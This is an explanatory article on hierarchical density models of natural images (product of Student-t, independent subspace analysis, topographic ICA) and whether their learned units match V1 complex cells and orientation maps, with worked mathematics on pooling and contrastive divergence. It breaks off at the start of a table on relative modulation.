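# Hierarchical density models of natural images: can their learned units be interpreted, and do they match complex cells and cortical maps?

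## Complex cells, cortical maps and density models

Hierarchical density models of natural images are statistical models that learn two or more layers of feature detectors from photographs, without labels or brain recordings. Training adjusts a model to give high probability to real images and low probability to everything else. Each learned detector, or unit, computes one number from an image. In several of these models, the second-layer units behave much like complex cells, a class of neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), where most of the signal from the eyes first reaches the cortex. The first-layer filters can also end up arranged much like the map of edge orientations across the V1 of a cat or a monkey. Researchers have taken these similarities as signs that the units are meaningful features of images, and that V1 itself may be adapted to the statistics of what animals see.

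### Simple and complex cells

The physiology goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. They defined a neuron's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where light can influence its firing. Neurons that carry signals out of the retina have concentric fields, in which light in a central disc excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the other way round. Hubel and Wiesel (1959) found cortical neurons whose fields also had separate excitatory and inhibitory areas, but in different shapes and arrangements. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) sorted 303 cortical cells from another series of cats into two groups.

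They classed 233 of the cells as simple. In a simple cell, the excitatory and inhibitory areas lie side by side with straight, parallel boundaries, so the receptive field has an orientation. The effects of light add up within an area and cancel between opposing areas. A map made with small spots was usually enough to predict, at least roughly, the cell's response to any other shape. The best stimulus was a slit, bar or edge lined up with the boundaries. For many cells, rotating the stimulus by more than 5 to 10 degrees greatly reduced or abolished the response. A small sideways shift also reduced it, because light then fell on an area of the opposite type.

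The other 70 cells were complex. Small spots often had no effect on them, or produced the same mixed response all over the field. Orientation mattered as much as for simple cells, but exact position did not. One cell responded to a slit at a particular orientation anywhere in a field 2 to 3 degrees across. Another responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region about 16 degrees long.

The counts are rough because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, without fully mapping their receptive fields. They acknowledged that some of these cells might have turned out to be complex on closer study.

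To explain complex cells, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each one receives input from several simple cells whose receptive fields share an orientation but are slightly staggered in position, so that an edge anywhere in the larger field drives at least one of the inputs. Neighbouring cells in the cortex did share orientations, and their receptive fields were scattered roughly as much as the scheme required. But nobody had traced the connections, and Hubel and Wiesel called such schemes "tentative".

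### The energy model of complex cells

The standard mathematical model of a simple cell is a filter that assigns a positive or negative weight to each pixel. The response is the weighted sum r = Σ W(x, y) I(x, y), where I is the brightness of the image and W the weight at each point. *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, 2009), a textbook on statistical models of early vision, describes the usual choice for W, the Gabor function. This function is a pattern of sinusoidal stripes that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope. It has a location, an orientation, a spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are) and a phase (where the stripes sit within the envelope). Real neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so one filter with outputs of both signs represents a pair of cells with opposite preferences.

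Physiologists often probe these cells with gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes whose brightness varies sinusoidally. Shifting a grating by one stripe cycle changes its phase by 360 degrees. A unit is phase invariant if its response stays nearly constant during the shift.

No single linear filter can give the same nonzero response to a grating at every position. With brightness measured relative to mean grey, shifting a grating by half a cycle swaps its bright and dark stripes, which turns the image into its own negative. The filter's output is a weighted sum of these brightness values, so it changes sign too. It can therefore stay constant only if it is always zero, meaning the filter does not respond to that grating at all. Adding more linear layers does not help, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Squaring one filter's output removes the sign, but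 the result still falls to zero twice in every cycle.

The energy model of complex cells uses two filters. They share location, orientation and frequency, and their phases differ by a quarter of a cycle. The model squares both outputs and adds them. As a grating shifts through phase φ, one filter gives A cos φ and the other A sin φ, where A depends on the contrast of the grating and on how well its orientation and frequency fit the filters. The sum is

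(A cos φ)² + (A sin φ)² = A² (cos² φ + sin² φ) = A²

at every phase. With A = 10:

| Phase φ | First filter, A cos φ | Second filter, A sin φ | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 0 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| 30° | 8.66 | 5 | 75 + 25 = 100 |
| 90° | 0 | 10 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| 135° | −7.07 | 7.07 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| 180° | −10 | 0 | 100 + 0 = 100 |

If the grating is tilted away from the preferred orientation, A shrinks and the output drops. The unit stays selective for orientation and frequency and loses only its dependence on phase. The cancellation is approximate when the filters are confined to a small window. The invariance is also limited in range, because a small pattern that moves out of the receptive field stops driving the unit. "Energy" here refers to the squaring, not to the energy function E(x) that many density models use to define a density proportional to exp(−E(x)).

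The energy model summarises how a typical complex cell responds, for instance that it responds almost equally to a white bar on black and a black bar on white. It does not fit every complex cell. The cell with the 16-degree field fired when a light came on to the left of the edge and when a light went off to its right, so it distinguished an edge from its mirror image, which a sum of squares cannot do. Hyvärinen and colleagues also warn against reading the model as a wiring diagram in which complex cells add up simple cells. The model is a formula for the output, which different circuits could produce.

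### Retinotopy, orientation maps and pinwheels

Neurons that sit close together in V1 tend to respond to nearby parts of the visual field, an arrangement called retinotopy. The review *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* reports that it holds in every mammalian species studied so far. The order is coarse. In one sequence of eleven neighbouring cells, Hubel and Wiesel found receptive fields scattered with no visible progression over an area about as large as the biggest field.

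The same sheet of tissue is also organized by preferred orientation. When Hubel and Wiesel pushed an electrode straight down through the cat's cortex, successive cells preferred the same orientation. When they inserted it at a slant, the preferred orientation changed along the way, sometimes by a barely detectable angle and sometimes by 45 to 90 degrees. They concluded that the cortex contains columns of cells with the same preferred orientation, and that each column is about half a millimetre wide at the surface.

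Optical imaging, which records activity across a patch of cortex at once, later replaced the picture of separate columns with a more continuous one. Preferred orientation varies smoothly over most of the surface, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*. Plotting the preference at each point gives an orientation map, which contains pinwheels, points around which the full 180 degrees of preferred orientations are arranged like the spokes of a wheel. Orientation maps and retinotopy are both examples of topographic maps, layouts in which neighbours have similar preferences.

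Primates, cats, ferrets and tree shrews have orientation maps with pinwheels, but rodents do not. Rodent V1 has many orientation-tuned neurons, but those with different preferences are mixed in a salt-and-pepper arrangement, with only a weak tendency for close neighbours to agree. For this reason, as Koch, Jin and colleagues (2016) note in *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex*, neuroscientists still debate whether the map has a function. The tuning of single units and their arrangement are therefore separate pieces of evidence when comparing a model with cortex, because a model could reproduce either without the other.

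### What a density model has to capture

A patch of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers, or a point in a 1,024-dimensional space. A probability density assigns a non-negative value to every point in that space. This value is roughly the probability that an image falls in a small region around the point, divided by the region's volume. A density model is a formula for this value with adjustable parameters. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the parameters to give the training images as high a density as possible. The density must integrate to one over the whole space, so assigning more probability to noise leaves less for photographs.

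Dependencies between pixels matter in a density model of images. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so plotting one against the other over many natural patches gives a cloud of points stretched along the diagonal. A model that treats pixels as independent can match the brightness histogram of each pixel perfectly, but images drawn from it look like television static, and it assigns very little density to real photographs.

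Adding correlations between pairs of pixels improves a density model but misses most of the structure that makes an image recognizable, including its lines and edges. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) showed this with principal components analysis, which uses only pairwise correlations. Most of the patterns it extracted from natural images covered the whole patch and resembled no known cortical receptive field. It also extracted similar-looking patterns from images whose phases had been scrambled, which destroys lines and edges but preserves pairwise correlations.

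### Sparse coding and independent component analysis

Their alternative was sparse coding, which describes each image as a sum of learned patterns, I = Σ aᵢ φᵢ, where the φᵢ are basis functions and the coefficient aᵢ is the amount of each pattern in the image. Training minimises an objective with two terms, the squared error between the image and its reconstruction and a penalty Σ S(aᵢ/σ), where σ is a scaling constant. The penalty is low when a few coefficients are large and the rest are near zero. The main experiment used S(x) = log(1 + x²), and two other functions gave similar results.

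Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on 16 by 16 patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. The functions started out random, but after about 400,000 patches the great majority had become localised, oriented and selective for a limited band of spatial frequencies, the three properties that characterise simple cells. A basis function is the pattern a unit adds to an image, which may differ from the pattern it responds to, so they also mapped the units with single spots, as a physiologist would. The resulting receptive fields were very similar in form to the basis functions. The quantitative match to simple cells was fair but not exact. The frequency bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves, against about 1.5 for simple cells, and the patterns were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2 in cortex. Tests on artificial images suggested that the method does not turn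 every input into edge detectors. When the training images were made of sparse single pixels or sparse gratings, it recovered the pixels or the gratings.

Sparse coding looks like an engineering trade-off, but it has a probabilistic reading. The penalty equals the negative logarithm of a prior density over the coefficients, one that treats them as independent and sharply peaked at zero with heavy tails. Independent component analysis (ICA), the other influential method of the 1990s, makes the density explicit. It uses as many filters as there are dimensions in the data, computes outputs sᵢ from the image x with a matrix of filters W, and assigns the density

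p(x) = |det W| · p₁(s₁) · p₂(s₂) · … · pₙ(sₙ).

Here each pᵢ is the density of one output, and the determinant keeps the total probability at one. On natural images, the most nearly independent outputs are also very sparse, so ICA learns the same kind of localised, oriented filters. The product of Student-t model, which gives each filter output its own heavy-tailed factor, belongs to the same family.

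ICA assumes that its outputs are independent, but on natural images they are not. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that the squares of the outputs remain correlated. Where one filter responds strongly, with either sign, certain others tend to respond strongly as well. No choice of linear filters removes this correlation. Olshausen and Field had ended their paper by presenting complex cells as an open challenge and asking whether the dependencies still left in natural images might account for them. Hierarchical density models address this question by adding a second layer of units to capture those dependencies, typically by pooling squared filter outputs, which is the operation in the energy model of complex cells. In many such models, researchers build in the squaring and adding, and training determines only which filters share a pool, or what the filters in a fixed pool look like.

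### Three claims and the evidence for each

When a learned unit resembles a complex cell, at least three different things might be true of it.

A unit may be describable in words, for example as responding to near-vertical edges of either polarity in the upper left of the patch. We can test this description by checking whether someone who has only the description can predict the unit's response to new images, including images chosen to make the prediction fail. A picture of the filter, or of the few patches that excite the unit most, suggests a description but doesn't test it. If retraining from a different random start yields a different set of units, the words describe an accident of the first run. None of these checks requires data from a brain.

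To show that a unit responds like a type of neuron, a researcher has to give it the stimuli that physiologists use, take the same measurements, and compare the results with the spread across real cells. The comparison also needs a control, because some similarities appear without learning. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that squaring and summing the outputs of filters with random weights already gives fairly flat responses as a grating shifts. Each filter's output rises and falls with phase at its own offset, so the fluctuations largely even out. Combining phase invariance with sharp selectivity for orientation and frequency does take learning. Even a full match would show only that the responses are similar. Two hand-written Gabor filters, with their outputs squared and summed, would also pass the grating test without showing how a cat's cortex works.

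Showing that a unit corresponds to something in the brain takes much more evidence. At a minimum, the model's units should predict how recorded neurons respond to images not used in the fitting, and do so better than equally flexible rival models. A claim about circuits also needs evidence about connections. Hubel and Wiesel thought the ideal would be to examine the inputs to a single cortical cell one by one, but judged the techniques of their day hopelessly inadequate for it. Evidence about development bears directly on the claim that cortex learns its features from natural images, and some of it fits that claim poorly. According to Zhao and colleagues, patterned activity appears in ferret visual cortex well before the eyes open, and it partly predicts the adult orientation map. Visual experience then refines this existing rough layout.

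## Why pooling produces invariance and maps: the mathematics

### The dependency that linear filters leave behind

A bow-tie plot shows the correlation between squared ICA outputs. For each value of one filter's output, measured over many thousands of patches, the plot shows the histogram of a second filter's output as a vertical strip. Every strip centres on zero, so the first output does not help to predict the sign of the second. But the strips are narrow where the first output is near zero and widen towards both ends, forming a bow tie, because the variance of the second output increases with the magnitude of the first.

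Two variables that share a random scale can be uncorrelated even though their squares are correlated. Suppose s₁ = d·g₁ and s₂ = d·g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are independent zero-mean Gaussian variables and d is a positive number that changes from patch to patch. The signs of s₁ and s₂ are unrelated, so s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated. But a large s₁² suggests a large d, and therefore a large s₂².

In photographs, part of this shared scale is overall contrast. Every filter responds weakly to a featureless patch of sky, while many respond strongly to a sharply lit patch. Hyvärinen and colleagues reduced this effect by dividing each patch by a measure of its contrast. This weakened the correlations between squared outputs but did not eliminate them. A second layer can model the remaining correlations because the sizes of the responses vary together more in some groups of filters than in others.

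### The product of Student-t model

Welling, Hinton and Osindero, in *Learning Sparse Topographic Representations with Products of Student-t Distributions*, proposed a density model for image patches that has a convenient form for adding such a layer. Osindero, Welling and Hinton (2005), in *Topographic Product Models Applied To Natural Scene Statistics*, later set it out in full. The product of Student-t model (PoT) first applies a matrix of filters J to the patch x:

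y = Jx.

Each filter output yᵢ then contributes one factor to the density. The factor has the shape of a Student-t distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian:

p(x) = (1/Z) · Πᵢ 1 / (1 + ½yᵢ²)^αᵢ.

The exponent αᵢ sets how quickly the tails fall off. The normaliser Z is the integral of the product over all possible images, and it keeps the total probability at one. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, the energy function of the model:

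E(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ log(1 + ½yᵢ²), with p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.

Each term is a penalty on one filter's response, and images with a low total penalty have a high density. The penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens. With α = 2, the penalty is 0.81 for an output of 1 and 7.86 for an output of 10, roughly ten times as much. A quadratic penalty, which corresponds to a Gaussian, would grow a hundredfold. The PoT therefore gives high density to images that produce many tiny outputs and a few very large ones. Osindero and colleagues describe each filter as a soft constraint that its output should be zero. A typical photograph nearly satisfies most of these constraints and strongly violates a few.

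When the PoT has as many filters as input dimensions, it is complete and mathematically the same as ICA with a Student-t density for each component. The two differ when they are overcomplete, with more filters or components than input dimensions. Overcomplete ICA still assumes its components are independent, but many combinations of them can produce the same image, so finding the best one usually takes an iterative search. The overcomplete PoT still computes its outputs with one matrix multiplication, but the outputs depend on one another. For example, when 441 filters are applied to 256 numbers, most combinations of 441 outputs are impossible.

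### Adding a pooling layer

The hierarchical PoT (HPoT) squares the filter outputs and adds them up with non-negative weights:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ², with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0,

or z = W(Jx)² in matrix form, where the square applies to each output separately. The energy function then applies the same logarithmic cost to each pooled output:

E(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ log(1 + ½ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ²).

If W is the identity matrix, each pool contains one filter and the model reduces to the PoT. If row i of W gives equal positive weight to just two filters, which differ only by a quarter cycle in phase, then zᵢ is the energy model of a complex cell.

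A pool of two filters reproduces the bow tie exactly. In a complete model with α = 2, weights of 1 and no overlap between pools, the second filter's output y₂ has mean zero and variance 2 + y₁², given the first filter's output y₁. The variance is 2 when y₁ = 0 and 18 when y₁ = 4. In a PoT with the same α and no pooling, the variance of y₂ is 2 for every value of y₁.

### Why co-active filters end up in the same pool

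Consider four orthonormal filters, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to one another. Set α = 2 and all nonzero pooling weights to 1. An image gives filters 1 and 2 a squared output of 8 each, and filters 3 and 4 an output of zero. If the pools are {1,2} and {3,4}, the first pool receives 16 and the second nothing, so the cost is

2 ln(1 + 16/2) + 2 ln(1 + 0) = 2 ln 9 = 4.39.

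If the pools are {1,3} and {2,4}, each receives 8, and the cost is

2 ln(1 + 8/2) + 2 ln(1 + 8/2) = 4 ln 5 = 6.44.

A lower cost means a higher density only if the two normalisers are equal. They are equal here because the filters are orthonormal, so their outputs are the image's coordinates along rotated axes, and swapping the labels of filters 2 and 3 turns one arrangement into the other. Both normalisers equal (2π)², or about 39.5, so the image has exp(6.44 − 4.39), or about 7.7, times the density under the first arrangement.

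Other images favour the other arrangement or neither:

| Squared outputs of filters 1, 2, 3, 4 | Cost with pools {1,2}, {3,4} | Cost with pools {1,3}, {2,4} |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 0, 0 | 4.39 | 6.44 |
| 8, 0, 8, 0 | 6.44 | 4.39 |
| 8, 0, 0, 8 | 6.44 | 6.44 |
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 4.39 | 4.39 |

How often each kind of image occurs determines which pooling has the higher likelihood. If filters 1 and 2 respond together more often than filters 1 and 3, pooling 1 with 2 gives the higher likelihood. If all four filters had independent outputs with the same distribution, the advantages would cancel and the two arrangements would have equal likelihood.

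The general reason is a line of algebra. Write a and b for half the squared outputs of two filters. Since (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab, putting the filters in separate, otherwise silent pools costs more than pooling them by

α log(1 + ab/(1 + a + b)).

This saving is zero if either filter is silent and grows when both are active.

Pooling never raises an image's energy, but it can still lower the image's density because it also increases the normaliser. A PoT with the same four filters and no pooling gives the first image in the table an energy of 6.44, the same as the wrong pooling, but its normaliser is only 24.4. Pooling the co-active filters gives the image 4.8 times the density it has without pooling, and the wrong pooling gives it 0.6 times that density.

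Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the result in terms of sparseness. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent quantities is closer to Gaussian than its parts, so pooling filters with independent outputs makes the pooled output less sparse. If two filters always have equal squared outputs, pooling them only rescales the distribution and loses no sparseness. A model whose cost function favors sparse pooled outputs therefore fits best when the filters in each pool are active together.

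### From co-activity to phase invariance

Two identical filters would be the most co-active pair possible, but pooling them would not give phase invariance. The sum would be a multiple of one squared output, which falls to zero twice in every cycle of a grating. A complete model rules out identical filters because its normaliser contributes the factor |det J| to the density, and this factor shrinks to zero as two filters become identical.

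Independent subspace analysis (ISA), which Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, introduced before the HPoT, isolates this part of the problem. It divides the filters into fixed, non-overlapping groups of equal size and learns only the filters. In the notation used here, its log-density is

log p(x) = Σₖ h(eₖ) + log|det J| + constant,

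where eₖ is the sum of the squared outputs in group k and h is a convex function such as −√e. Choosing h(e) = −α log(1 + ½e) gives a complete HPoT in which W encodes the fixed groups. In practice, ISA also requires the filter outputs to be uncorrelated on the training images, which keeps the filters in a group from becoming copies.

Two Gabor filters with the same location, orientation and frequency, but phases a quarter of a cycle apart, have nearly uncorrelated outputs even though they respond to the same edges and textures. They are about as similar as two filters can be under the constraint that their outputs be uncorrelated, and adding their squared outputs gives a phase-invariant unit.

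This makes phase invariance likely but does not guarantee it. The same formula also allows groups of filters that differ only in orientation, whose pooled output could be invariant to orientation. Which invariance emerges depends on the images. When Hyvärinen and colleagues trained ISA on 50,000 patches, with 64 groups of four filters, the filters within a group had similar orientations and frequencies, slightly different positions and very different phases. They concluded that phase invariance gives a better statistical description of natural images than orientation invariance does.

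ISA also leaves some of what it learns undetermined. Suppose two filters in a group produce y₁ and y₂, and replace them with filters that produce

y₁′ = y₁ cos θ + y₂ sin θ and y₂′ = −y₁ sin θ + y₂ cos θ.

The rotation changes neither the sum of squares nor |det J|, so every image keeps the same density. If the original filters were a quarter of a cycle apart, the rotation shifts the stripes of both by the same phase. The data can determine the pair as a unit, but not the phase of either filter. The phase shown in a picture of one filter from such a group may therefore depend only on the random start of training. Unequal pooling weights or overlapping pools generally remove this exact freedom.

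The outputs of a pair of filters, y₁ and y₂, can also be written as a radius and an angle. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that under ISA the radius and angle are independent and the angle is uniformly distributed. For two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, the radius measures how strongly the pattern is present and the angle gives its phase, so every phase is equally probable under the model.

### Auxiliary variables

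Training these models requires samples from them, and drawing samples directly from the HPoT density is difficult. Welling and colleagues made it easier by adding one hidden positive variable uᵢ for each pool, with the joint density

p(x, u) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ [uᵢ(1 + ½zᵢ) + (1 − αᵢ) log uᵢ]).

The extra variables do not change the density of the images. Integrating over one of them gives

∫ u^(α−1) exp(−u(1 + ½z)) du = Γ(α) / (1 + ½z)^α,

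with the integral running from zero to infinity. Apart from the constant Γ(α), this is the original factor for that pool.

Both conditional distributions are standard. Given an image x, the uᵢ are independent, and each follows a Gamma distribution with shape αᵢ and rate 1 + ½zᵢ. Given u, the image follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance (JᵀVJ)⁻¹, where V is a diagonal matrix whose entry for filter j is the sum of uᵢ over all pools, weighted by Wᵢⱼ. A program can therefore use Gibbs sampling, which alternates between drawing u given x and drawing x given u.

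The variable u is a precision, or inverse variance. Its mean given the image is α/(1 + ½z), which in the worked example is 2 for a silent pool and 2/9 for a pool with z = 16. An active pool implies low precision, so all of its filters can have large outputs of either sign. The pool can therefore be read as estimating the shared scale that produces the bow tie.

Osindero (2004) checked this in *Contrastive Topographic Models* on two neighbouring filters from a trained model. He rescaled their outputs using the estimated precision, so that activity in the pools shrank them. The rescaled outputs were much closer to independent, and most of the bow tie disappeared. This suggests that the second layer had captured the dependency it was designed to model, at least for this pair.

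### Contrastive divergence and its bias

Maximum-likelihood training changes each parameter θ, such as a filter weight, in the direction

⟨∂E/∂θ⟩ over samples from the model − ⟨∂E/∂θ⟩ over real images,

where the angle brackets denote averages. The second average is easy to compute. The first one comes from the normaliser and requires samples from the model's own distribution, which could take a very long run of Gibbs sampling after every small change to the parameters.

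Contrastive divergence, a method due to Geoffrey Hinton, replaces the long run with a short one that starts from the data:

1. Take a batch of real patches and average ∂E/∂θ over them.
2. For each patch, draw u given x, then a new patch x given u. Repeat for k steps, often just one.
3. Average ∂E/∂θ over the altered patches.
4. Change θ by a small multiple of the second average minus the first.

The update lowers the energy at the real patches and raises it at the altered ones. If the model fits well, sampling does not change the patches systematically, so the two averages cancel.

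The shortcut introduces a bias. Osindero writes its objective as a difference of two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure the mismatch between two distributions:

KL(data ‖ model) − KL(altered patches ‖ model).

Maximum likelihood minimises only the first term. *Learning Energy-Based Models as Generative ConvNets via Multi-grid Modeling and Sampling* (2017) explains that the two methods nearly agree when the short run brings the patches close to the model's distribution.

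The usual update does not follow the exact gradient of this difference either. Changing a parameter also changes where the short run ends, and the algorithm omits the resulting term because it is hard to compute. Hinton's simulations suggested that the term was small enough to ignore. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020) reports that the term is not negligible and adds an estimate of it to training. In simulations in *Convergence of Contrastive Divergence Algorithm in Exponential Family* (2016), more sampling steps tended to reduce the bias. The method is still in use, and *Learning with Local Search MCMC Layers* (2025) describes its gradients as biased.

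Osindero lists more specific risks. If the model assigns a low energy to a region far from any photograph, short runs that start from photographs may never reach it, so training may never correct the mistake. If the data form widely separated clusters, the model may get the shape of each cluster right but their relative probabilities wrong. The final parameters can also depend on the sampling method. He did not see the first two problems in his own work, though he conceded that the second might be hard to detect.

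The first-layer filters of a complete model can be checked directly because their exact gradient is available. Osindero and colleagues trained a PoT with one-step contrastive divergence and an equivalent ICA model with the exact gradient, both on the same 150,000 patches, and the filters were very similar. The bias of contrastive divergence is therefore unlikely to explain why complete models learn oriented filters. This check does not cover overcomplete models or learned pooling weights, whose exact gradients are much harder to compute. For overcomplete models, the team also often used an approximate sampling step, which they expected to become less accurate as the number of filters grew.

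### Why fixed neighbourhoods produce a map

The HPoT learns the weights in W, and the order of its filters has no meaning. The topographic PoT instead places the filters on a square grid, fixes W so that each pool averages the squared filter outputs in a small neighbourhood, and then trains the filters. Opposite edges of the grid join, so no filter sits at a border.

In the earlier example, the pools were free to vary, and co-active filters came to share one. If the pools are fixed instead, the likelihood is higher when co-active filters occupy positions that already share a pool.

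A ring of four positions shows the effect. The pools are {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}, with α = 2 and weights of 1 as before. Suppose an image gives two of the four orthonormal filters a squared output of 8 each and the other two zero. If the two active filters are adjacent, the pools receive 16, 8, 0 and 8, for a total cost of 10.83. If they are opposite each other, all four pools receive 8, and the total cost is 12.88. Moving orthonormal filters around the ring does not change the normaliser, so the image again has 7.7 times the density when its active filters are neighbours.

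On a two-dimensional grid, overlapping neighbourhoods turn this preference into gradual change across the grid. With 3 by 3 neighbourhoods, each filter contributes to nine pools. Filters next to each other in a row share six of these pools, diagonal neighbours share four, and filters two steps apart in a row share three. Filters three steps apart share none, so the benefit of being active together declines with distance.

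Osindero and colleagues also explain the effect through the shape of the cost function. In the worked example, adding a squared output of 8 raises the cost function by 3.22 if the pool is empty, but by only 1.18 if the pool already holds 8. A filter therefore adds less to the total if it tends to respond when its neighbours have already activated their shared pools, as filters with similar locations, orientations and frequencies do.

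Changing a filter's phase by a quarter of a cycle alters its weights completely but hardly changes which patches tend to produce a large squared output. The argument therefore predicts smooth maps of orientation, frequency and location, but does not require a smooth map of phase.

Hyvärinen and colleagues contrast this with methods that place filters side by side when their weights are similar, as measured by Euclidean distance or the dot product. Both measures depend heavily on phase, so they would separate two filters that differ only in phase. They also give no consistent reason to cluster filters that share a low frequency but differ in other ways.

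The mathematics explains why nearby units are similar, but it does not prove that a map must contain pinwheels, since several large-scale layouts could have the same local similarity. Pinwheels are observed in trained maps, and they have to be compared with cortex separately.

### Topographic ICA has the same objective

The fixed neighbourhoods came from an earlier model. In *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001) proposed using the dependencies that remain after ICA to arrange the components on a map. In their generative model, hidden positive variables uₖ, one for each point on the grid, set the variances of nearby components. Given the variances, the components are independent Gaussian variables, and a linear mixture of them produces the image.

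To obtain the density of the components sᵢ, one has to integrate over all the hidden variables:

p(s) ∝ ∫ exp(−½ Σₖ uₖ Σᵢ π(i,k) sᵢ²) · Πᵢ p(uᵢ) · Πᵢ √(Σₖ π(i,k) uₖ) du.

The number π(i,k) is positive if positions i and k are neighbours and zero otherwise. The square roots make this integral intractable, because each one mixes several hidden variables. Hyvärinen and his co-authors replaced the sum under each root with its own term, π(i,i)uᵢ. All the terms are non-negative, so dropping some of them can only make the result smaller, and the approximation is a lower bound on the true density. The integral then splits into separate integrals, one for each grid point. With filters B, the quantity to maximise is

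Σ over images of [ Σₖ G(Σᵢ π(i,k)(Bx)ᵢ²) + log|det B| ],

where the function G depends on the distribution chosen for the hidden variables.

Osindero and colleagues showed that this is the log-likelihood of a complete topographic PoT. The proof rests on the normaliser. In a complete model, the change of variables y = Jx gives

Z = (1/|det J|) · ∫ exp(−Σₖ αₖ log(1 + ½ Σⱼ Wₖⱼ yⱼ²)) dy.

The remaining integral does not contain J. With W and α fixed it is a constant, so

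log p(x) = −Σₖ αₖ log(1 + ½ Σⱼ Wₖⱼ (Jx)ⱼ²) + log|det J| + constant.

The two objectives are identical up to a constant if B = J, π(i,k) = Wₖᵢ and G(τ) = −α log(1 + ½τ), with the same α for every pool. Osindero and colleagues omit the minus sign in G, but it is needed because the objective is maximised. G also takes this form if each hidden variable uₖ is the square of a standard Gaussian variable. In that case G(τ) = −log(1 + τ) plus a constant, which corresponds to α = 1 and doubled pooling weights.

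The equivalence applies to the objective that topographic ICA optimises, which only approximates the density defined by its original generative model. In the complete case, topographic ICA and the topographic PoT share this objective, apart from details such as the exact form of G, the constraints on the filters and the training algorithm, so similar maps from the two models are not independent confirmations of a theory. The models diverge when there are more filters than input dimensions.

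They also differ when the pooling weights have to be learned. The approximate objective of topographic ICA lacks a normaliser that depends on these weights, so, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, maximising it over them gives an absurd answer. Setting every π(i,k) to zero makes every pooled output zero, which is where G reaches its maximum. Contrastive divergence avoids this because its average over altered patches replaces the missing term. Score matching also works, since it does not need the normaliser. Hyvärinen's *Publications by topic* lists a 2010 paper with Urs Köster that used score matching to learn both layers of a related model.

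### What the researchers build in and what training determines

The models share most of their second layer but differ in which parts they leave open.

| Ingredient | ISA | HPoT | Topographic PoT and topographic ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer filters | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Squaring before pooling | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Non-negative pooling weights | Built in | Built in | Built in |
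| Pool membership | Fixed groups of positions | Learned | Fixed neighbourhoods |
| Grid | None | None | Built in |

Fixing the groups in ISA sets the size of each pool and prevents pools from overlapping. The patterns that share a pool are still learned, because training can place any filter in any position.

Squaring the filter outputs guarantees part of a pooled unit's phase invariance. Shifting a grating by half a cycle only reverses the sign of each output, so the squared outputs and the unit's response do not change. Training has to produce both invariance to smaller shifts and selectivity for orientation and frequency, a combination that pools of random filters lack.

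Osindero and colleagues call the squaring "somewhat arbitrary" and give a version that raises the absolute value of each filter's output to a different power. Osindero says that the Student-t form was also chosen largely for convenience, because it allows fast sampling, and that preliminary trials with other heavy-tailed functions gave similar results. Because the weights are non-negative, activity in one filter can never reduce the output of a pool, so the second layer cannot represent a unit that one orientation excites and another suppresses.

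All these models concentrate on dependencies between squared outputs, but other dependencies are possible. *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* (2015) describes a method that learns which components depend on each other and allows linear correlations between them. When applied to the outputs of 144 simulated complex cells responding to natural images, the method found some pairs of components with strong linear correlations and strong correlations between their squares.

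Training both layers of the HPoT from random weights worked poorly, so Osindero and colleagues set W to the identity matrix, trained the filters, and then allowed W to change. The filters stayed much the same in the second stage. The pools in that experiment therefore group filters that a single-layer model had already learned, and the result does not show that the two layers could be learned together from scratch.

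In overcomplete models, some filters tended to shrink towards zero, which the team prevented by controlling the filters' lengths. They admitted that one could call this "something of a fudge", but argued that it made biological sense for all units to receive comparable amounts of input. They named the first-layer units "simple cells" and the second-layer units "complex cells" when they defined the model, before testing either layer with a grating. They described the link to neuroscience as "somewhat speculative".

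## Probing units with gratings, as physiologists do

Physiologists often classify V1 cells as simple or complex by showing each one a drifting grating at its preferred orientation and frequency. As the stripes move, their phase within the receptive field cycles repeatedly. A simple cell fires in a burst once per cycle, when bright stripes cover its excitatory areas and dark stripes cover its inhibitory ones. A complex cell keeps firing throughout. Researchers can test a model unit the same way by computing its response to the grating at each phase.

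### Relative modulation

The usual summary of this test is relative modulation, written F1/F0. F0 is the mean response over a cycle, minus the cell's spontaneous firing rate. F1 is the amplitude of the part of the response that rises and falls once per cycle, at the grating's own frequency. If r(φ) is the response at phase φ, then

F0 = (1/2π) ∫ r(φ) dφ and F1 = (1/π) |∫ r(φ) e^(−iφ) dφ|,

where both integrals run over one cycle. For a response that never goes below zero, the ratio lies between 0 and 2, and it reaches 2 only when all the firing happens at a single phase. By convention, cells above 1 are simple and cells below 1 are complex.

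The table gives the ratio for three idealised units. The half-rectified filter replaces negative outputs with zero. The quadrature pair is the energy model of complex cells, which uses two filters a quarter of a cycle apart.

| Unit | Response at phase φ | F0 | F1 | F1/F0 | Lowest response, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
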